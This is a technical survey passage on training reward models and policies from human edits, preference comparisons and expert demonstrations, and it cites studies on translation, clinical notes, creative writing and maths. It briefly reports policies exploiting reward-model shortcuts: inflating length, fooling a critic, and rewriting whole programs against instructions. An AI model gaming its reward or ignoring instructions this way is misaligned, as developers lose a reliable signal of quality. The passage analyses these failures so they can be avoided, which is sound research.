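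With real edits of machine translations, Berger and colleagues also got their best results by first fine-tuning on the edited versions and then training on the pairs. This beat fine-tuning alone by at most 1.2 points on the 100-point automatic metrics they used.

Misra's results come from simulated users and three runs per method. The DPO and combined models also tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, so the team trimmed the repetition before scoring. A more basic limitation is that the score is an edit distance, so it measures how much editing a method saves the user, which isn't quite the same as how well the method writes.

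### Large faults and small edits

Sometimes changing one word fixes the worst error in an answer. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations to see how thoroughly professional translators edited them. The errors included negated statements and swapped numbers, which take seconds to fix.

Suppose a 40-word answer tells a patient to take a tablet every four hours when it should be every eight. Correcting the number changes one word in 40, for an edit distance of 0.025. Turning an accurate answer of the same length into bullet points might change half the words, for an edit distance of 0.5. A model trained to predict these distances would learn to penalize the formatting problem 20 times as heavily as the dosing error.

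A preference pair works much better for small edits. It records that the edited version is better, however small the change, and a small change leaves few possible reasons for the preference. When two answers differ in a single number, a reward model can't attribute the preference to length or tone. In DPO, every word before the change has the same probability in both versions and cancels out, so the training signal comes only from the number and the words after it. The pair still doesn't record how serious the error was, so developers who need that information would have to ask the editor.

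Edit distance also exaggerates the importance of length. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) studied physicians who reviewed notes and patient messages from an AI system called g-AMIE. Many of their edits shortened the notes, such as by removing the system's justification for its list of possible diagnoses. Deleting a correct but unwanted paragraph adds far more to edit distance than replacing a wrong diagnosis does. Edit distance is still a common measure in research on AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Although it is a reasonable measure of clinicians' workload, it is a poor measure of draft quality.

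The distance between a new output and an old edited version is an even worse guide to quality. Dhaipule and colleagues found that StalePO moved the new model's translations further from the stored edits, while fine-tuning moved them closer. Judged by distance, fine-tuning was the better method, but StalePO improved far more translations.

### Changes of taste

One doctor may turn a note's bullet points into prose while another does the reverse, and each edit improves the note for the doctor who made it. If the two preferences are equally common, they cancel out in pooled data. Otherwise, the reward model learns the majority's preference as if it were quality.

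In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) tried to separate *personal* edits, which reflect a clinician's own habits, from *global* ones, which would improve the note for clinicians in general, but the two were hard to tell apart. Three nurse practitioners agreed unanimously on only 16 of 25 edits, and a language model matched their majority verdict on 13. When the team removed the edits that the language model had tagged as personal, two of the three models they tested lost some of the benefit of training, so those edits probably weren't all matters of taste.

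Another approach is to give the same draft to several editors. Sarti and colleagues had three translators edit each text, and counted a passage as a major error if all three changed it and a minor one if two did. A change that only one editor makes is more likely to be a matter of taste, but it could also fix an error the others missed. Using three editors also triples the cost of editing.

### Edits that add a fault

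An editor may correct a date and insert a false claim in the same edit. If the correction adds 1 point of quality and the false claim subtracts 2, the edited version is worse than the draft, and a preference pair that marks the edited version as better has the wrong label.

A less obvious version of this problem seems to be common in medicine. Clinicians add facts they learned from examining the patient, which aren't in the material the model received. These additions are usually true and improve the note, but a model that learns to add such details will have to make them up. Jeong and colleagues estimate that about 46% of 30,000 clinician-edited notes from a commercial product contain at least one unsupported addition or other unsupported change. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and the team scaled this down after a researcher's review of 20 notes suggested that 80% of the flags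 were right. That review was very small, and it doesn't account for unsupported changes the language model missed.

The commercial notes aren't public, so the team created a dataset for their training experiments by having GPT-5.5 edit AI-drafted hospital summaries to match the content and style of summaries that clinicians had written for the same patients. Fine-tuning three small models on the edited versions brought their summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the patient records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a five-point scale.

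Jeong's team then split the edits into *atomic edits*, the smallest changes that each serve a single purpose, and reversed the unsupported ones before training. The models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits. When the model was trained on the filtered edits instead, its summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases.

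These experiments trained policies, but the same edits could mislead a reward model. If the edited version regularly contains more specific clinical details than the draft, a reward model may learn to favour such details whether or not the records support them. Atomic edits might also help here, because a developer could make a separate preference pair from each supported change.

### Drafts that nobody changed

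In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) treat a robot's uncorrected action as "good enough", and the robot learns nothing from it. This avoids mistaking the teacher's tolerance for approval, but the robot stops improving once the teacher stops correcting it. In two of their three simulated environments, performance levelled off short of what the teacher wanted, which they attribute to the teacher being too tolerant for the task.

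The share of drafts that editors leave unchanged varies widely between datasets. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, editors left 57% of the English–Russian translations unchanged but only 6% of the English–German ones. Automatic quality scores for the test sets don't suggest that the Russian drafts were better. The Russian and German drafts scored about the same on one metric (93.1 and 92.8), and the Russian ones scored lower on a larger version of that metric (91.4 against 94.5). Such scores aren't strictly comparable across languages, and the texts also differed, with the Russian data coming from software and the German from Wikipedia. The Russian editors may have had simpler sentences, lower standards or less time.

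Planted errors can help show whether an editor left a draft untouched because it was good or because they missed its errors. If an editor doesn't correct a statement that was deliberately negated, their other untouched drafts deserve little trust. Without this check, the choice of loss matters, because supervised fine-tuning and learning from costs both reinforce any error the editor overlooked. Preference pairs are safer because an untouched draft doesn't produce a pair.

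## Reward models trained on edited outputs

In theory, an edit makes a good preference pair even when the change is small. Three projects that collected human edits show how well this works in practice: one on creative writing, one at Meta, and one at Nvidia.

### Polished paragraphs

LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished) is a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models drafted and professional writers edited. Each paragraph is 150–400 words long and has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In a paragraph about a narrator waiting in a car during a storm, the editor's changes included cutting a clause that compared the rain to the narrator's heartbeat, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

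*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,000 of these paragraphs to train Writing Quality Reward Models in three ways. In pairwise training, the model reads both versions and picks the better one. It sees each pair in both orders so that position doesn't predict the answer. In scalar training, it reads one version and predicts its score, with squared error as the loss. Combined training uses both kinds of example, with four examples per paragraph. A model trained only on pairs doesn't score texts individually, so a developer couldn't use it directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

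The team tested the models on a benchmark of 4,729 judgments from five datasets. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge picked the better text. The first column shows the team's best model, a small one with combined training. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| Texts compared | Trained on edits | Pangram | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's paragraph and AI imitation | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
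| Published stories and AI stories | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| AI drafts and edited versions (LAMP) | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Author's paragraph and student's imitation | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| AI answers from Arena | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

The average gives each dataset equal weight. If the datasets are weighted by number of judgments instead, the edit-trained model's accuracy is 70%. In the first and fourth rows, the team assumed that the author's version was better without having anyone compare the texts.

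Scalar training alone averaged 73.4% and pairwise training alone 67.7%. The gap suggests that knowing how much an edit improved the text helps, but nearly all of it comes from the stories, the smallest dataset, with only 72 distinct pairs.

Nine professional writers then checked the reward model's scores. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts, and versions of the same models fine-tuned on LAMP revised each draft 20 times. The team discarded revisions that scored below the draft. The writers ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision. The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the highest-scoring one. The difference between the two revisions is the most informative result because it measures how much the reward model's choice improved on a random one.

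Overall, the writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but 80% when it was more than three points. A developer could therefore use the size of the gap to decide which choices to trust.

### Do general models still misjudge writing?

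GPT-4o picked the author's paragraph over the AI imitation only 7.5% of the time, which is far below chance and shows a strong preference for AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues' conclusion that leading language models barely beat chance at judging writing was therefore not quite right. The newer o3 did not share this preference on those pairs, and it matched or beat the edit-trained model on three of the five datasets.

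Some later models still prefer AI-written text. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers removed a section from a published paper and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. When the same two models judged the sections, they preferred the replacement 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on the writer and the judge. When they scored the sections against a standard checklist instead, the replacement always won. The researchers assumed that the original section was better. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

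In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an automated judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's.

Language models can judge writing better when none of it is AI text. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of stories from Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with readers' preferences 73% of the time, and reward models trained on similar pairs reached 78%. So a language model that judges human stories reasonably well may still judge edits poorly, since editing usually makes AI text read less like AI text. Anyone planning to check edits with a language model should first test it on pairs that people have compared.

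### An extra step in Llama 3

When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it added an editing step to the kind of comparison it had used for Llama 2. After annotators chose the better of two answers, Meta encouraged them to improve it by editing it themselves or telling the model what to fix, so the "edited" answer isn't always a person's own writing. With this step, some prompts have three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected.

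Of the three possible pairs, only chosen over rejected comes from a direct comparison. Meta assumed that the edited answer was better than the chosen one, and therefore better than the rejected one. Editing is useful because it starts from the better answer. An editor can remove a fault that both answers share, which comparing them can't reveal.

Annotators followed a different procedure when the model used tools such as a search engine. They compared two messages at each step, but if both had major problems, they edited one instead. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. Without the option to edit, annotators would have had to mark a bad message as preferred and continue the conversation from it. They could not edit what the tools returned.

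Meta did not report the effect of the edits separately, so Llama 3 is evidence that a large developer found the editing step practical, but not that the step improved the reward model.

### Good edits, bad edits and copies

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of annotators comment on each answer, and kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most, as they did with the preference labels. A separate group then edited the answer to address those comments. The team left out answers that most annotators found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, or not helpful at all, because they would have needed a complete rewrite.

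Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected these disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often. This is probably because an editor who admits to a serious problem then has to fix it, while a commenter only has to point it out. The team had the affected answers edited again, so each draft had both a bad edit and a good one.

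Wang and colleagues first trained a model with supervised fine-tuning to produce an edited answer from a draft and the comments. The model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. The researchers suspect this happened because the loss counts every word and editors keep most of the draft, so a model can get most words right by copying.

The way the model generates text probably makes this worse. Suppose a draft has ten places where an editor might make a change, and the model gives each change a probability of 30%. Copying is still more likely at each place, so a model that always picks the most likely next word, as the team's did, returns the draft unchanged. If it sampled words according to their probabilities instead, it would return the draft unchanged only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

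To fix the problem, the team trained a reward model on two pairs for each of 3,274 drafts. One pair ranked the good edit above the bad edit, and the other ranked it above the unchanged draft. Both pairs are necessary because a model trained only on the second kind could learn to score any change as an improvement, while a model trained only on the first would get no training signal to penalize copying the draft.

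Reinforcement learning with this reward model ended the copying. Its effect on overall quality was less clear, as the Arena Hard benchmark score rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error. This reward model also had a narrower use than most, because it scored revisions of a given draft in light of given comments.

### Pairs that differ by a few words

If a reward model is a weighted sum of text features, as in coactive learning, the Bradley–Terry loss changes the weights in the same direction as the coactive update. It scales each change by 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already assigns to the edited version being preferred. A small edit changes few weights, so the model learns little from it, and it learns nothing from an edit that leaves its features unchanged.

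Studies of ordinary preference pairs suggest that the difference in quality matters more than the number of words. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), policies learned poorly from pairs whose answers had similar reward scores. *DCRM* (2025) proposes judging a pair by its difference in reward relative to the distance between the texts. In simplified form, this is (P − 0.5) divided by the number of changed words, where P is the probability a reward model assigns to one answer being better. If P is 0.9, the pair scores 0.4 when one word differs and 0.004 when 100 words do. Because the measure relies on an existing reward model, it can't identify valuable edits that the model doesn't score higher.

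LAMP provides more direct evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues undid the writers' edits, about eight per paragraph, and restored them one at a time. Each restored edit raised the median score by 0.2, even though the model's training data contained no half-edited paragraphs. This shows that the model can detect small changes, but a gap of 0.2 is in the range where writers agreed with the model only 55% of the time. All the changes were also improvements, so a model that rewarded any departure from the draft would have passed the same test.

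A better test would include edits of the same size that do no good. Replacing words with equally good ones should leave the score level, and putting a deleted cliché back should lower it. *Not X, but When* (2026) takes a similar approach to sentences of the form "not X, but Y", a habit of AI writing in Mandarin. The researchers reordered such phrases or kept only the positive half. These edits had about the same effect on language models' scores whether or not the original contrast had served a purpose.

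### Polish and length

In each LAMP training pair, the better version is AI text edited by a person and the worse version is unedited AI text. A reward model could therefore get every pair right by detecting human writing, without judging quality. Human edits leave detectable traces. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study of 6,500 texts in which expert editing made AI text harder to detect, while text edited by a model still did not pass as human.

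A model can use this shortcut to raise its score on the benchmark. Pangram, which is built to detect AI text and not to judge quality, scored slightly higher than o3. Without the comparisons between authors and AI imitations, the averages are 67.9% for the edit-trained model, 63.5% for o3 and 56.2% for Pangram. Detection therefore accounts for more than half of the edit-trained model's ten-point lead over o3. But the edit-trained model does more than detect AI text, since it beat Pangram by 20 points on pairs in which people wrote both texts.

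The team later added 180 human-written paragraphs to the training data. They gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a score of 10, and every paragraph by a creative writing student published in a literary magazine a score of 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9, and language models working from short prompts medians of 4.8 to 6.6. Chakrabarty and colleagues take these scores as evidence that language models write poorly without good source material. But a model that had only learned to recognize human prose would produce the same pattern.

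To separate the two explanations, a developer needs good AI writing or bad human writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) offers a source of good AI writing. Expert judges preferred human writing to AI writing 82.7% of the time when the AI had only instructions and examples in its prompt. After developers fine-tuned the AI on a particular author's books, the figure dropped to about 38%. A reward model that assumes human writing is better would be wrong on most of the pairs from the fine-tuned AI.

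*Aligning Autoresearch* includes a check with weaker human writing. Its researchers optimized checklists to score papers' original sections above AI replacements, which again could teach a model to tell human from AI text. When they applied the checklists to papers of different quality, the human sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in well-written papers but by only 0.37 in poorly written ones. A pure detector of human text would have given similar gaps in both groups. HelpSteer3's pairs of good and bad edits would also work as a test, since people wrote both kinds.

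Length is another possible shortcut. In HelpSteer3, bad edits shortened the draft by 122 characters on average, perhaps because deleting is easier than writing. Good edits lengthened it by 33, making them about 10% longer than the bad ones. After reinforcement learning with the reward model, the average answer grew from 2,284 to 2,614 characters. Some of this growth may have occurred because the model stopped copying, so it doesn't prove that the model learned to favour length.

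An easy check is to train a simple classifier on only surface features, such as length, punctuation and sentence length. If it picks out the edited version as often as the reward model does, there is little evidence that the reward model has learned anything beyond those features. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ran this check on its own pairs, and the classifiers never exceeded 65%. It also tested whether reward models kept their preferences after both answers had been paraphrased. That test is sensible for edits that correct facts, but paraphrasing could erase the improvement when an edit is to style.

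Developers can also remove the cues from the test data. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used pairs of creative texts matched for length, grammar and factual accuracy. Reward models that output only a score picked the human-preferred text 52.7% of the time, compared with 81.8% for models that reasoned in writing first. Neither group was trained specifically on edits, but the result shows that a reward model can do well on ordinary benchmarks and still judge style poorly.

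### Scores on unedited outputs

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the policy's unedited outputs, but a dataset made only of edits contains no comparisons between two unedited outputs. Editors also tend to leave some things unchanged. If they fix the phrasing of a story and keep the plot, the pair provides no evidence about the plot, even though two unedited outputs may differ mainly in plot.

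The best available evidence on this problem is the Arena row of the benchmark, where the edit-trained model picked the preferred answer in 51.0% of 1,959 pairs of unedited AI answers, which is indistinguishable from guessing. This result is discouraging, but it has other possible explanations. The website visitors who judged those answers may have cared more about content than prose. Some of the answers were also far longer than anything in LAMP, and even o3 reached only 59.6%.

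The revisions in the study with nine writers came from models fine-tuned on LAMP, so they probably resembled the edited paragraphs the reward model had learned to favour. The study therefore supports using the reward model to choose among such revisions, but not necessarily to score whatever a policy writes.

To test an edit-trained reward model directly, a developer could have the people who made the edits compare pairs of raw outputs from the current policy, then measure how often the model agrees with them. The developer could also train a second reward model for comparison, using ordinary comparisons that cost as much as the edits. If the edit-trained model does well on new edits but no better than chance on raw outputs, it isn't suitable as the reward for reinforcement learning. Llama 3's triples offer some protection against this problem because each includes a comparison of two unedited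 answers.

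## Expert demonstrations and whether other feedback can replace them

An *expert demonstration* is an example of good work that a skilled person produces from scratch, rather than by editing a draft. The expert might write an answer or play through a game. The record contains the prompt and the expert's answer, but no worse answer to compare it with. This is enough for supervised fine-tuning, which only teaches the policy to imitate, but a reward model needs a comparison because it has to learn which answers deserve low scores as well as which deserve high ones.

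Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning learns a reward from demonstrations by comparing the expert's answer with every answer the expert could have written. A method that needs less computation compares it with one answer sampled from the policy.

### Comparing with every possible answer

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour. In the version from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the expert produces answer a with probability

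P(a) = exp(r(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(r(a′)) over every possible answer a′. This is the earlier formula for a person's choice, with β = 1 and all possible answers in the choice set. Training looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, so for each one it tries to increase

ln P(a) = r(a) − ln Z

Without the last term, the reward model could succeed by giving every answer a huge score. Because Z grows when other answers score well, the model has to score the expert's answer higher than the alternatives.

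Z also makes the method hard to use. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) identifies estimating Z as the main computational challenge. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token answers, and Z has a term for each.

In a small grid world, many paths pass through the same square, so an algorithm needs to compute the sum over everything that might follow that square only once. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a recursion that exploits this to avoid computation that grows exponentially with path length. The recursion doesn't help with text. What a writer can sensibly write next depends on everything written so far, so two answers that have diverged never return to the same state.

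Training needs only the gradient of ln Z, which is an average over answers drawn from P. Suppose the reward model gives the four answers from earlier their true rewards, so that A, B, C and D have probabilities of about 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. If an expert writes D, the gradient pushes the score of D up by 1 − 0.64, or 0.36, and pushes the scores of A, B and C down by 0.03, 0.09 and 0.24. The more probable of these other answers are pushed down more. When experts write each answer exactly as often as the model predicts, the pushes cancel out and training stops.

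A developer can therefore sample answers instead of listing them all. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive a version for language models in which P(a) is proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β). Here π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, as in DPO. This P is the policy that reinforcement learning would ideally produce from the reward r, so the policy itself can supply the samples:

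1. The policy answers a batch of prompts for which expert answers exist.
2. The reward model raises its scores for the expert's answers and lowers them for the policy's.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the new scores, and the cycle repeats.

The result is approximate, because after a few training steps the policy isn't yet the ideal one for the current reward.

A separate reward model may not be necessary. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward for each token. The paper recovers this reward from the fine-tuned model, measures it relative to a baseline, and uses it for further reinforcement learning.

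### Comparing with a policy sample

The method that requires fewer resources turns each demonstration into an ordinary preference pair. The policy answers the same prompt, and the developer marks the expert's answer as the better one. The developer then trains the reward model on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

For a single pair, this loss changes the reward model in the same direction as step 2 above but, as with edits, the change shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows. A lead of 1 point scales the change by 0.27 and a lead of 5 points scales it by 0.007, at which point the model learns almost nothing more from the pair. This is a drawback when the lead comes from something trivial, because a reward model that can recognize the expert by punctuation tends to learn little else.

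The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that preference labels can be noisy and expensive, and that sharing data with annotators can raise privacy concerns. Pairing an expert's demonstration with the policy's answer and assuming the expert's is better avoids these problems because nobody compares the answers, but it also means nobody checks the labels. This assumption is safe when the policy is weak. If the policy has improved until its answer is better on 60% of prompts, 60% of the labels are wrong, and the reward model learns to penalize the improvement.

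### Puzzles, maths and poems

Cai and colleagues tested RARO, a method that builds on these ideas. One language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it receives the expert's answer and the policy's answer in either order, reasons about them, and picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

The critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the policy's, and about 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it should pick an answer only when it has more than about a 55% chance of being right. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Without ties, a policy that had caught up with the expert would receive 1 or 0 at random, which would give it no useful training signal. Half of the critic's pairs use policy answers from earlier in training, because otherwise the policy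 cycled through old ways of fooling the critic that the critic could no longer detect.

The experiments used three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations. DeepMath has about 103,000 maths problems, and their known final answers served as demonstrations. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems written by humans, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one. GPT-5 also judged the model's poems against the originals.

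| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model (% correct) | DeepMath, 7B model (% correct) | Poetry, 7B model (% of wins against the human poem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Repeated DPO, expert preferred to sample | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

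RARO beat fine-tuning by 14 to 19 points on every task. Repeated DPO also learned from pairs of expert and policy answers but did no better than fine-tuning here, so the pairs alone don't explain RARO's success. Removing any of RARO's main parts lowered accuracy on DeepMath. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 41.3% for the full method, 38.6% without ties, and 35.9% when the critic had to answer without reasoning first, which is about the same as fine-tuning (35.7%).

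The critic is also useful after training. Using it to judge a knockout tournament among 16 of the policy's answers to each DeepMath question raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The critic was trained on pairs that each included an expert's answer, but it could still choose between two answers from the policy. By contrast, the reward model trained on edited paragraphs did no better than chance on raw Arena answers.

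The poetry result is less certain. The 25% win rate, which means the human poem still won about three times in four, depends on a single language model's judgments of the poems. Training on this task was also unstable, with both roles' rewards swinging up and down.

### Learning the style instead of the quality

An expert's answers differ from a policy's in many ways unrelated to quality. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate demonstrations from policy samples using eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. Although the title refers to humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations. They then used the classifier's output as the reward for a model they had already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

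The researchers found that the classifier scored longer answers higher. When they froze the classifier, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored a random demonstration above a random policy answer only 8% of the time. When they kept retraining the classifier on the policy's latest answers, length stayed near 650 tokens. A language model judge preferred the resulting policy to the original model 85.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained with the frozen classifier and 79.0% for fine-tuning alone.

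When length was not among the features, freezing the classifier made little difference (83.7% against 84.6%). Retraining mainly protects against features that the policy can inflate, and a reward model that takes the full text as input has many such features.

Distinguishing expert demonstrations from the policy's answers is also easier than ranking the policy's answers. In another of the team's tests, the classifier scored demonstrations above policy answers 83% of the time for one audience and 91% for another. But the answer it picked from 16 candidates beat a random candidate only 58% of the time, perhaps partly because the candidates were so similar.

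Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, saw a related problem with 22,000 human-written bug fixes for competition programs. A classifier learned to distinguish the human fixes from the policy's. A policy trained only to fool the classifier copied the small size of human edits, but its fixes were no more likely to work. A policy trained only on whether the program passed its tests rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to. Multiplying the two rewards gave no reward to fixes that failed the tests, however human they looked. This raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

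RARO did improve correctness from demonstrations alone. This may be because its critic writes out its reasoning and is given the expert's answer alongside the policy's, while Damani's classifier judges one fix at a time without written reasoning. RARO's weak results without critic reasoning support this explanation, though the two studies used different tasks and models.

Developers can also choose the pairs so that style is a poor clue to which example is better. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) replaces the expert's text with outputs from a model fine-tuned on it and compares these with outputs from the starting model, so both texts in each pair are model outputs. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mix expert and model text. Their good examples include the policy's own reasoning whenever it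 reaches the expert's final answer, and their bad examples include expert reasoning with errors inserted.

Fanconi's method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, using the best of three reward designs in each. On school maths problems with human demonstrations, one model reached 85.8% accuracy with the method and 70.1% with fine-tuning. The reward could also locate mistakes. When the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in the reward fell within one token of the change up to 66% of the time, against about 12% expected by chance. But the method checks answers against the expert's final answer, so it wouldn't work for tasks without a single correct answer, such as writing a poem.

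### The case for judging instead of writing

Expert demonstrations are slow to produce, and there is a strong argument for spending the money on judgments instead:

1. People can recognize better work than they can produce.
2. Judging an answer is cheaper than writing one.
3. Comparisons keep working once the policy writes better than the annotator, while demonstrations would hold it back.

Many members of the Llama 2 team (2023) initially preferred written answers, which carry more information than a choice between two outputs. They checked 180 examples and found that their fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those annotators had written by hand, so they shifted effort towards comparisons. They noted that annotators' writing varied a lot, and that a model trained to imitate it learned from the worst examples and could write only as well as the best annotators. The team thought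 people were more consistent when they compared answers. These observations come from hired annotators writing general chatbot answers, so they are weak evidence about specialists working in their own field.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) make a similar argument about video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Someone who doesn't know how to play a game can't demonstrate it but can still judge which outcome is better. Their agents surpassed the human expert at Pong and Enduro, which even perfect imitation couldn't have achieved.

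The argument that judgments take less human time than demonstrations is weaker than it looks, because a judgment also carries less information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of human time, but their annotators compared clips lasting under two seconds. The annotators who compared long answers for CH-Wang and colleagues needed 419 seconds per pair, which yields at most 9 bits an hour at one bit per choice.

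### A proof the rater cannot follow

Suppose a policy writes two 30-page proofs of the same theorem, and one has a fatal gap on page 19. A rater without training in the field can't find the gap. If nothing else about the proofs influences the choice, the rater picks the sound one half the time, and a vote among five such raters does no better. In practice, features such as tidy notation or a confident tone usually influence the choice, and the reward model will learn to reward them.

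Checking a proof properly can take as long as writing one, and a quick judgment skips that work. Cai and colleagues chose DeepMath partly because checking an answer often means solving the problem again, whereas anyone can check a Countdown solution with a little arithmetic. With models of the same size, RARO came within 3.3 points of the automatic checker on Countdown but was 9.6 points behind on DeepMath. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a larger gap on DeepMath is what one would expect if judging is harder when checking is harder.

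With an expert demonstration, a developer can create a preference label without a rater. For example, a mathematician who understands a theorem writes a proof, and the developer labels it as better than the policy's attempt without anyone having to read the attempt. The label is right if the attempt is flawed, but if the policy has found a correct and shorter proof, the label is wrong and nobody would notice.

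A mathematician who can write the proof can usually check someone else's too, so this case supports hiring a suitable expert, but not necessarily having the expert write demonstrations. It also shows that comparisons keep working after the policy overtakes the annotator only while the annotator can still follow the policy's work. Annotators can follow work that is better than they could write themselves, but only up to a point.

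### When every output is bad

Suppose the rater is a capable mathematician who immediately sees that all four of the policy's attempts start from the same false lemma. In a comparison, the rater can choose the least bad proof but can't report that all four fail, so the reward model learns to score clearer writing higher even when it is built around a false lemma. Ratings are better here because all four attempts can receive the lowest score, but they don't show the policy what a correct proof looks like.

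Judgments can only reward a good answer if the policy sometimes produces one. The more answers someone can judge, the less often the policy needs to do so. In Cai's Countdown experiment, the starting model solved only 2% of the puzzles, but reinforcement learning with an automatic checker raised this to 57.7% without demonstrations. The checker judged 16 attempts at each puzzle. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, 28% of these groups of 16 would contain a correct solution. An annotator comparing two attempts at a time would see a correct solution in only 4% of pairs, and would need to compare many thousands of pairs to teach the policy much.

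Ibarz and colleagues found the same limit in games that require a long series of correct moves before the player scores any points. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. Every clip showed an agent getting nowhere, so annotators had little reason to prefer one clip over another. With demonstrations, the agent reached parts of the game where its behaviour began to vary in quality.

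Raters' judgments can replace demonstrations when the policy already produces some good answers and the raters can recognize them. If the policy produces no good answers, someone has to supply one.

### When an edit can replace a demonstration

Editing takes more skill than judging but less than writing from scratch. Whether the edited text is as good as a demonstration depends on the draft and on how much the editor is allowed to change.

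An editor who is free to replace the whole draft can produce anything a demonstrator could. In simulations by Metz and colleagues, an expert agent corrects an agent's attempt by starting from the same position and acting entirely on its own, and the simulator keeps the result if it scores higher. The same recordings then serve as the demonstrations. The only difference is that the reward model compares corrections with the original attempt and demonstrations with random behaviour.

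A good draft has the same effect. Most of the programs in Damani's dataset presumably needed only a small repair, and the team used the repaired programs as complete examples of good work. Editing can also let people produce better demonstrations than they could write from scratch. For example, someone who could never have written a difficult proof may still notice that one inequality points the wrong way and correct it.

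When a draft has the wrong plan, editing it can produce a worse demonstration than writing from scratch. Suppose answers A and B share a bad plan and answer C has a good one. An editor who works sentence by sentence turns A into B, a gain of 1 point, while an expert starting from scratch would have written C, worth 3. The preference for B over A is still correct, so the pair is safe for training a reward model. But B is a poor target for supervised fine-tuning, because it would teach the policy to follow the bad plan with better sentences. A developer who wants editors to abandon such drafts must explicitly allow this and pay for the extra time. Even then, the edited text may keep more of the draft's wording and structure than an answer written from scratch.

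Editing has a clear advantage over comparing in one of the two hard cases above, when every output is bad, because the editor can write something that wasn't among the options. But if the fault is a false lemma at the start of a proof, repairing it means writing a new proof, and the editor needs the skills of a demonstrator. In the other case, when the annotator can't follow the proof, editing may do more harm than comparing. The annotator will correct the spelling and leave the gap on page 19, which teaches the reward model that good spelling is what separates the two versions. Worse, the annotator may "fix" a correct step that looks unfamiliar, which mislabels the pair.

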